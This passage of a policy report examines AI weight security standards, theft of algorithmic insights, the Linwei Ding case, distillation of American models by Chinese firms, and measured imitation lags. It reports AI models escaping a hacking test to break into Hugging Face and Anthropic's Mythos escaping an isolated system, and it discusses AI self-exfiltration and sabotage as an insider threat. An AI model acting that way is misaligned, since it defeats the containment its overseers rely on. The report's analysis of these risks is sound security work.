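- Chips would need security features that current ones lack. Manufacturers take years to develop these, so a developer has to ask for them long before it needs them.

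The standard doesn't estimate how much these measures would burden AI companies, and specialists disagree about it. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that the number of people with authorised access to weights must fall to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that the extreme separation of information in secret government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that official clearances take too long. She also doubted that leading engineers would agree to live next to a data centre in the desert. Nevo is less worried. He told AI Frontiers, for its article *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly on the frontier models.

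The precautions matter to the argument about leaving because they slow the leader down. If they delay it by six months, a rival doing its own research has six more months to catch up.

### Would such a facility hold?

Thiergart and colleagues say only that it "could plausibly thwart" the top operations of the most capable states. They say private companies may be unable to vet people well enough without government help, and that it may be impossible to secure long-distance links between sites, even with several layers of encryption. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and the facility has not yet been built.

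RAND claims that a developer cannot currently defend an internet-connected system against a determined state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. This is narrower than the claim, which people sometimes make, that no networked system can resist such a state. Nevo told AI Frontiers in 2025 that there was no reliable way to put an AI system online and know that an attacker couldn't extract its weights. He compared this with cryptography, where decades of trial and error have shown that people can use a secret key 100 million times without giving it away. AI has no such track record, so for a developer that serves the public, the pessimists probably have the better case for now.

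A purpose-built facility could protect the weights better, but isolation alone doesn't guarantee safety. RAND's list of well-defended organisations that suffered severe breaches includes Iran's nuclear program and several US intelligence agencies. The best-known attack on the Iranian program was sabotage, which required getting a small piece of harmful code in, whereas a weight thief has to get terabytes out. A physical limit on outgoing data is designed to stop that kind of theft. It would do much less to prevent sabotage or the theft of algorithmic insights, which might fill only a few lines of code. A facility with such a limit could therefore plausibly keep its weights secure for years and still lose much of what a rival needs to build a similar model.

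### Does AI help the thief or the guard?

These judgements mostly assume human hackers, but AI systems have become good at hacking. In May 2025, Thiergart considered it a milestone that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with their usual safeguards off, when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack took them hours, while a talented human would typically have needed a couple of weeks, according to unnamed sources in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that frontier models could do this.

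In the RAND study, a large stock of unknown software flaws is one of the things that set the leading states apart from everyone else. If AI makes such flaws easy to find, mid-level intelligence services could probably attempt thefts that only a few could manage before.

Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, provided the tools' safety guardrails don't block their work. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the July attack with proprietary AI models, the guardrails blocked its requests, so it used a Chinese model instead.

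Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more may depend on the system being defended. A large company network runs a lot of old software, and an attacker needs only a few flaws in it. A weight enclave runs very little code, so a defender with a capable AI might be able to check all of it, and a hardware limit on outgoing data does not require flawless software. A state that alone had AGI would also have the best tool for checking its defences. These points are inferred rather than measured, however, and the Hugging Face attack tested neither an isolated enclave nor a defender with the stronger model.

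Thiergart and colleagues warn that an AI system might also smuggle out its own weights or sabotage research, and they treat this as a new form of insider threat. Many of the defences against spies would help, but the draft has none designed specifically for this threat. Business Standard reports that in April 2026 Anthropic described a test in which a researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then took further steps that the company found more worrying.

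### Is one national project easier to guard?

A single project has fewer copies of the weights and fewer people near them than several competing companies do. When several companies have similar models, a rival can pick the one with the weakest security. The government behind a single project can also supply what companies lack, such as security clearances, the encryption equipment used to protect state secrets, and possibly access to trusted chip factories.

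But a national project is also a bigger target. AI Frontiers argues that rivals would regard nearly any effort to infiltrate, disrupt or steal from it as justified. They could recruit spies at every level of the organisation, tamper with its hardware and attack its network. The project might also be unable to complete background checks on many of the people it most wanted, since by some counts nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China.

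Extra attacks can cancel out better security. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt on a company has a 5% chance of success and a rival makes ten independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. If a national project cuts the chance to 2% per attempt, but its importance attracts 30 attempts, the overall chance is about 45%. The project lowers the risk of theft only if its security improves faster than the number of attempts grows.

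A state thinking of leaving a joint project would also need time to prepare its defences. Thiergart and colleagues stress that nobody can add secure buildings and chips at short notice. If the state started on its defences only after leaving, it would spend its first years working in weaker facilities, with its rivals already alert to what it was trying to build.

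## What would the thief still lack?

A state that stole a model's weights could run the model as soon as it had loaded them onto enough chips. It could also adapt the model with further training and use copies of it for research. But it would not have the owner's data centres or the knowledge needed to build the next model, and it would catch up with the owner only if it could get these some other way.

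*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the study of weights, compares what a thief gains from stealing weights and from stealing algorithmic insights. Stolen weights are useful immediately but provide only one model. A better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

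Weights also reveal some of the methods behind them. But the file contains no training data and no record of failed experiments, so a thief could have a working model without knowing which parts of its design matter. This may matter less with AGI than with today's models, because a stolen system that could do AI research might help the thief work out what was missing, although it could not supply the chips.

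### What a fifth of the compute buys

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner uses half its chips to run 100,000 copies of its AGI and the other half to train a successor, which takes four months. A thief with a fifth as many chips, split the same way, could run 20,000 copies. If the thief knows the training method and training time depends only on compute, training its own successor would take 20 months. It could finish in 10 months by using every chip for training, but then it couldn't run the stolen model.

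The thief might be able to run fewer than a fifth as many copies. The insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss include techniques for running a model quickly and cheaply, and a thief who lacked them would get less out of each chip.

How much the shortage matters depends on the task. In a contest to do the most research, 20,000 automated scientists would probably lose to 100,000. A state that wanted the design of one weapon, or a list of flaws in its rival's networks, might need far fewer. A leader could therefore keep much of its economic lead after a theft and still lose some of its military advantage.

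The 20-month figure also holds only if the thief's chips and methods never improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If a thief with a fifth of the owner's compute started with equally good methods and kept up with both trends, it could match the owner's current model in about seven months without a longer training run. If export controls or a lack of money stopped it from adding chips, it would need about a year and a half to match that model through better methods alone.

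The owner would keep advancing in the meantime, so the thief would stay behind. But on these trends, a fivefold shortage of compute delays the thief by months rather than stopping it.

### One theft or a standing leak

A stolen model falls behind as the owner builds new ones. Suppose the owner finishes a new model every four months and the thief builds nothing itself. A thief that steals a model on the day it is ready is level with the owner for four months and one generation behind for the next four. By the end of the second year, it is five generations behind. If the thief instead has permanent access and needs two weeks to copy each new model, it is behind for only two weeks in every four months.

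The illustrative model of leaving treats catching up as permanent, which fits a thief with permanent access much better than one who steals a single time. In the second case, the leader pulls ahead again with its next model, which it alone has, though the thief still has AGI in the old copy.

A thief would find it hard to keep stealing weights, since every theft could alert the owner, but a spy might pass on methods for years. The more plausible danger is probably a single theft of weights combined with a steady leak of methods, after which the thief would mainly lack chips.

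### Why is know-how harder to guard?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include among algorithmic insights ways to train a model, improve it after training and run it more efficiently. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that stole this technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a model, but could have made every language model it trained much more useful.

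They consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in May 2025, and listed 44 ways to obtain insights. Most also apply to weights. The six new ones include drawing information out of employees in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning from former employees. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit some of the 44, such as exposed passwords and former employees. They worried most about human sources, including staff who accidentally reveal something at a conference.

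A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but researchers have to know a method to use it. The same method may exist as code on a laptop, in an internal document and in the memories of everyone who worked on it. Even the most valuable insights can be small. Workshop participants said an overheard phone call could leak an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

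Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISLs), which match the five levels for weights and address the same attackers. Each level includes the measures below it:

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Basic security, private AI systems for internal testing |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, formal exit procedures for departing staff |
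| ISL3 | Formal compartments for information, screening of new staff, no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Encryption that separates compartments, strict rules on foreign travel, remote work only from approved places |
| ISL5 | Isolated and shielded buildings, no remote work, living quarters on site, nobody working in more than one top compartment |

The last rule in the table is especially awkward, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts largely agreed that the strictest measures would be costly and that the threat from states was serious, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Even with strict compartments, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that completely isolating insights would be extremely difficult and perhaps infeasible.

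All this rests on expert judgement, and the study doesn't measure how often insights leak or how much a thief gains from them. Some insights lose their value without any theft, because other researchers make the same discovery within weeks.

### What did Linwei Ding take from Google?

The best-documented case of AI trade-secret theft involved computing infrastructure rather than weights or a recipe for training a particular model. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and networking hardware,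 and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. These secrets could help a rival get more out of its compute, which a thief with stolen weights would need to do.

Ding wanted them for business. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. The Justice Department says he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

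In August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Timing was a large part of the problem. At an earlier hearing, the judge doubted that Ding's actions in September or October 2023 could prove what he had intended when he uploaded the files months before, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

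The theft convictions stand, and in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

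The public record doesn't show that any rival gained much. According to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), Ding's lawyers argued at trial that nobody had proved any commercial use of the material. The jury convicted him, but a theft conviction doesn't require the thief's company to succeed. Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The US State Department sanctioned the company in October 2026, accusing it of having "engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft, which leaves open whether Zhisuan benefited.

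The case is better evidence of how easily know-how can leak. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, Google detected unauthorised uploads in December 2023, about 19 months after Ding began. He was one engineer with ordinary access, and no court has found that a state was helping him. A careful spy with a government's support might have gone unnoticed for longer, and court cases don't include thefts that nobody detected.

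### Staff who change jobs

A rival can also get know-how by hiring people, without stealing anything. An employer can stop a departing engineer from taking documents, but she will still remember which experiments worked. Managers move too. The Straits Times reports that Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, joined the Chinese search company Baidu in 2017 to oversee its AI work. He quit a year later and joined the American start-up investor Y Combinator to help create its Chinese arm. When Y Combinator abandoned that expansion, he and his team continued the business as MiraclePlus. Careers like his show that people take experience across borders, but not how much it speeds up a new employer's work.

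A government could restrict such moves more tightly than a company can, but the restrictions would make researchers harder to recruit.

If a state left a joint project, its former partners' researchers would still know the methods the project had shared with them, and no security program could undo that. Any lead in methods would have to come from what the state discovered after leaving.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

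Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe a theft month by month in *AI 2027*, a scenario they wrote as a best guess in April 2025. The scenario is not evidence, and they say their uncertainty grows substantially for events after 2026. It is still useful as a worked example because it puts the compute gap, the theft and the owner's next model on one timeline.

An invented American company, OpenBrain, leads the race, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, some of it on older chips that are harder to work with. Its spies have been collecting OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years. They think they can steal the weights too, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. So they must either steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one that they may no longer be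 able to steal.

They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. Agent-2 is OpenBrain's best model, so the theft closes nearly all of the six-month gap in models. But OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, so the stolen copy starts falling behind immediately, and DeepCent first has to get it running efficiently. In March, OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of Agent-2 to make the breakthroughs that lead to Agent-3, and then runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3. The American government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team to prevent another theft.

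When both sides use the same model, it adds more to the progress of the side with more compute. Suppose that, without AI help, OpenBrain makes one unit of progress a month and DeepCent, which has less compute, makes half a unit. If DeepCent steals Agent-2 and the model triples both rates, OpenBrain makes 3 units a month and DeepCent makes 1.5. DeepCent then falls behind by 1.5 units a month instead of 0.5. Without the theft, it would fall behind by 2.5.

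Russia does worse in the scenario. It fails to steal the weights, and the algorithmic secrets its spies routinely collect are of little use because it has no notable AGI project.

In the scenario, the gap reopens quickly because OpenBrain makes a major breakthrough within weeks of the theft. If progress were slower, the stolen model would stay near the frontier longer and the theft would be more useful. A later AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, reuses the theft of Agent-2, so it isn't independent support for the forecast.

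### How much of the prize survives a theft?

If a thief with less compute doesn't catch up, the leader keeps part of the exclusive prize, and even a small part can change whether a state leaves a joint project. In the illustrative model, whose numbers are invented, a strong state with a 70% chance of winning and a four-month lag gets about 352 from leaving and 380 from staying. Those figures assume that the winner loses its whole advantage once the rival has a copy.

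Suppose instead that a quarter of the advantage lasts permanently, whichever side wins, because the winner has more chips. Leaving is then worth about 424 to the strong state, so it should leave. It would break even if about a tenth of the advantage lasted. For a weak state with a 20% chance of winning, the value of leaving falls from about 332 to 284, because copying the winner no longer makes up for losing.

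A gap in chips probably won't last for ever. If the loser closes it after another three years on average, the strong state should leave only if more than a third of its advantage would survive the copying. That is a large share to keep, but a fivefold lead in compute might be enough. So the argument that quick imitation favours staying is weakest for a state with far more chips than its rivals.

A state that built AGI first but had fewer chips than its rival could fall behind, not just lose its lead, if the rival stole the weights. A rival with five times the compute could run five times as many copies.

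## How much of a model can be copied from its answers?

A rival that can't steal a model's weights may still be able to distil it by training another model on its answers. Engineers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. This is uncontroversial, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

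### How distillation works

A developer first chooses questions in an area where its own model is weak, such as programming. It asks the teacher these questions and stores the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows. It discards answers that are wrong or badly written, then trains the student on the rest until it tends to produce those answers itself.

The collection of answers can be quite small. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements, and company and government documents for a report that The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one of the papers, from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further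 train a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query, since a developer can train on the same answer many times.

The teacher's best answer may be too hard for the student to learn from, so it matters which answers are kept. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) tests a method in which the teacher writes several solutions to each problem and the student trains on the one to which it assigns the highest probability. When the teachers were commercial models that outsiders can only query, this raised a small student's scores by an average of 4 points over ordinary distillation.

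A teacher can also grade the student's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had Anthropic's Claude model grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours the ones that score well. Other developers have a teacher write tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. This goes further than copying, because a student that practises this way can find solutions the teacher never wrote down.

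### Probabilities, reasoning or plain text

How much a student learns from each answer depends on how much of the teacher's output it can see. A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every possible token a probability and then picks one. If the student can see all these probabilities, training adjusts it to make the following quantity as small as possible:

**loss = −Σₜ Σₐ pₜ(a) × log qₜ(a)**

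Here pₜ(a) is the teacher's probability for token a at position t, and qₜ(a) is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two match everywhere. If the student sees only the text, pₜ(a) is set to 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all the others, so training makes the written token more likely.

Suppose a teacher model completing a diagnosis gives influenza a probability of 60%, a cold 30% and pneumonia 10%. A student model trained on the full probabilities learns all three figures from one question. A student trained only on the text learns that the teacher wrote "influenza", and its developer would have to ask the same question many times to estimate the probabilities. Outsiders usually get only text, so they need more answers to learn the same amount.

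Visible reasoning helps a student much more than a final answer does, because it contains steps that also work on other problems. Most commercial services hide it and show only a short summary, but this gives them limited protection. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a small student on reasoning reconstructed from what OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini shows its users. That student scored 52.4% on a mathematics test, compared with 16.4% for one trained only on the summaries and answers. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that small students could do about as well without the full reasoning as with it. Both studies used students far smaller than a frontier model.

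Training a student model on another model's final answers alone can make it worse. One student model that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 71.2% on the mathematics test before this training and 61.0% afterward.

### What have American companies and agencies alleged?

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to rival OpenAI's at a much lower cost. That month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, though it was still reviewing "indications" that this had happened, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025).

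Anthropic published much more detailed allegations in February 2026. It said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China:

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
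| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |

DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the total, but it didn't necessarily gain the least. Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had shown how fewer than a million samples from a larger model could drastically improve a smaller one. A modest number of well-chosen answers or grades might therefore improve a model more than millions of routine ones.

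Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, a distiller can move on to each new model as soon as it goes on sale, whereas stealing a model's weights yields only that model.

Anthropic is well placed to know what happened on its own service, but less so to know what the three companies gained. It says it linked the accounts to the companies with high confidence, using technical records that in some cases matched the public profiles of company staff. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, and it uses the campaigns to argue that Chinese progress doesn't show the controls have failed.

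In a memo of 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation but named no companies. According to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026), the office also conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but said they seem comparable on "select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. The concession is more credible because the White House had an incentive to stress how much China was getting.

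The joint NSA, FBI and CISA advisory of September 2026 described distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and listed the American models each company had allegedly used. For Moonshot it listed 18, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies also criticized the best-known figure for the cost of a Chinese model, DeepSeek's $5.6 million for training V3, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

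The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the companies' work. But the amount of data a company collects doesn't show how much of its model's ability comes from that data. According to SecureWorld's summary, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of R1 and V3 and targeted models including GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 first appeared, so GPT-5's answers could have improved only later versions of R1 and V3.

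Many of the documents Reuters reviewed came from the people who did the work, which makes them a useful check on these claims. Besides the Shanghai project, they include a 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and refine training material in other languages for smaller models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI programmers, then trained a smaller model on those plans. Reuters concluded that distillation has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

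All three papers describe openly published work, and the two later ones used American models that were no longer the newest. By February 2026, GPT-4o was more than a year and a half old. The papers are good evidence that distillation is common in China, but weaker evidence that the leading companies depend on it.

### How have China and the companies replied?

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the American complaints a deliberate attack on the development of China's AI industry, according to CNN. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said China's progress reflected its self-reliance and strength in science and technology. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the White House memo as a sign of American unease about China's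 advances, especially its open-source models.

Chinese officials gave a more specific answer in private. An American official told Reuters that, at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but contain no instruction to companies to distil American models. The three US agencies said only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence that Beijing had directed the campaigns.

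Some Americans in the industry also regard learning from rivals as normal. Naveen Rao, then a vice president at the software company Databricks, compared it in 2025 to carmakers buying one another's engines to examine them. CyberScoop points out that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, writers and news organisations who say the companies trained on their work without permission. These replies are about whether distillation is fair, not whether it helps a follower catch up, and Rao seems to assume that it does.

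Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in the progress of Chinese models, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. All three were anonymous, and their claims could both be true, since the main factor can still be one of several. How much distillation contributes matters to a state that plans to cut off its rivals' access. A company that has made its own advances in model design would keep much of its momentum without answers from American models, while one that relied on distillation would slow down sharply.

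### How close can a student get to its teacher?

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled experiments on many pairs of teacher and student models, ranging from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters (individual weights). The students learned from the teachers' full probabilities, and the researchers then measured how well each student predicted ordinary text.

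Better teachers generally produced better students, and a few students outperformed their teachers. But past a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to a gap in learning capacity that leaves the student unable to model the teacher closely enough to benefit from it. If the same is true of much larger models, a rival with too few chips to train a large student could not learn everything an AGI's answers contain.

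They also compared distillation with ordinary training on text. Distillation was more efficient only up to a certain amount of compute, which was larger for larger students. Beyond that, ordinary training did at least as well, given enough data. If a developer would have to train a teacher just to produce one student, it does better to train the student directly.

A rival that distils the leader's model doesn't have to pay to train the teacher model, because the leader already has. Distillation should therefore help most when a follower is short of compute, and American export controls are meant to put Chinese companies in that position. But Anthropic says that distilling at scale still requires advanced chips, partly because the distiller has to train the student model.

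Busbridge and colleagues didn't test the situation that the accusations describe. They trained student models from scratch on the teacher's full probabilities, whereas a Chinese company would typically start with a capable model and have only the text of the teacher's answers. They also measured how well the students predicted text, which is an imperfect guide to how well a model can write software or do research.

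A follower needs more than the leader's answers to overtake the leader. It could combine the strengths of several teacher models, or train its own model by reinforcement learning until it outperforms all of them. Each method takes additional skill and compute. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. A company that depends on distillation this way could stay close behind the leader for years without passing it.

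### Why the accusations don't measure months

A state considering a solo program needs to know how much distillation shortens the imitation lag. Anthropic says distillers can acquire capabilities in "a fraction of the time" that independent development would take, but it doesn't estimate the fraction. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders will find it hard to measure how much a given campaign improves a model. The gain probably varies with the capability, the student model's design and the skill of the company using the data.

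It is hard to measure how much distillation helps a company, because nobody can observe how the company would have done without it. A rival six months behind the leader might otherwise have been seven months behind, in which case distillation saved it one month, or a year behind, in which case it saved six. The leader could have recorded 16 million exchanges in either case.

Benchmarks may also overstate a distilled model's ability. If a developer collects the leading model's answers to the kinds of problems found in well-known tests, its own model may match the leader on those tests but remain weaker at unfamiliar work. If the White House is right that this happens, the true lag is longer than the test scores suggest.

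A company could measure how much distillation helps by training two versions of a model with the same compute, one with the leading developer's answers and one without, and checking how many months the leader took to get from the weaker version's level to the stronger's. Companies accused of distillation have little reason to publish that experiment. A cruder test is to cut off followers' access to the leader's model and see whether they fall further behind, as they should if they depend on distillation.

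### Keeping the model away from outsiders

A state that never offers its AGI to outsiders prevents distillation through public access. AI companies already do this to some extent. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it protects its intellectual property partly by choosing carefully which advanced capabilities to include in the models it releases.

But withholding a model is expensive. According to Just Security, American laboratories spend billions on training and try to recover the money through subscriptions and fees. A government could fund its program from taxes instead, but it would still give up much of the growth and research that wide use of AGI could bring. It would also lose the chance to win foreign customers while it had the only such system, and winning them is one way to make a temporary lead last.

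A state might try to get some of both by selling only to customers it trusts. Anthropic's experience suggests this is hard to do at scale. It didn't sell Claude in China, but the accused companies reached it through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The three US agencies recommend quietly giving worse answers to accounts suspected of distillation. SecureWorld objects that a distiller can look much like a legitimate heavy user, so some honest customers would get worse answers without knowing it. A state that dealt with a few dozen vetted organisations could watch each of them closely, but its market would be much smaller.

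Whether withholding a model is worth the lost revenue depends on how else a rival could get the same capability. In the illustrative model, whose numbers are invented, a rival has three independent routes to the leader's capability, which take 24, 12 and 8 months on average. Suppose these are the rival's own research, distillation and theft, respectively. If the state withholds its model, blocking distillation but not theft, the rival's average lag rises from four months to six. For a state with a 70% chance of winning, this raises the value of leaving the joint project from about 352 to 357. That gain equals about half a month of sole possession of AGI, which is worth 10 a month in the model, so even a modest loss of revenue would cancel it.

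If the state has already stopped theft, withholding the model closes the second of the two faster routes. As in the earlier calculation, leaving is then better than staying if the state loses less than about 18 by withholding. A state with poor security has little reason to give up its customers, because its rivals will probably get the model anyway.

Withholding a model also doesn't stop rivals from using answers they have already collected from earlier ones. If a state's companies sell their models until shortly before AGI, rivals can distil every model sold up to that point. The state's lead would then depend on how much better its withheld model is than its last public one.

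A secret model still has users inside the program, and one of them could pass its answers to a rival. In the earlier example of a hypothetical secure facility, a thief needed more than six years to extract the weights at 10 kilobytes a second. A million answers of 1,000 words each take up about six gigabytes, so someone who could use the whole connection unnoticed would get them out in a week.

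## How long do rivals now take to catch up?

It is hard to tell how much time distillation saves a follower, but the total imitation lag is easier to measure, because developers announce their models and outsiders can test them. The usual method is to pick a score, find the first model that reached it, and count the months until a rival matched it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with an index that combines several hard tests. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and Z.ai might need more or less than 3.4 months to reach that score.

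Most studies compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of how far behind China is.

### What have testers found?

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models in the world, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one capabilities index. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. An earlier Epoch study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months.

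The 2026 figure uses a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch randomly resamples its test results many times to estimate how much chance could change the scores, and it counts an open-weight model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open-weight model must have the higher actual score, the lag rises from four months to six.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in hacking ability, which probably matters more to a military rival than most skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2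 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the network attacks, though AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

That narrowing may not have lasted. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made a large jump in hacking ability in April, and AISI warned that its results didn't show whether open-weight models would match that jump. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best of them, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's own index of hacking ability.

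The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has found somewhat longer lags. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from school examinations. CAISI treats each model as a pupil and each task as an exam question, and assumes that

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

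It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, which puts all the models on one scale. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a day before V4 Pro came out. According to CAISI's fitted scores, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds two more lags for a model that other testers had also examined. They range from two months to seven:

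| Who assessed GLM-5.2, and on what | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, on coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months or less |
| yaroslavvb, on a general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, on short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, on hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, on attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

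Rivals took longer to catch up a few years ago. Developers of open-weight models needed more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML.

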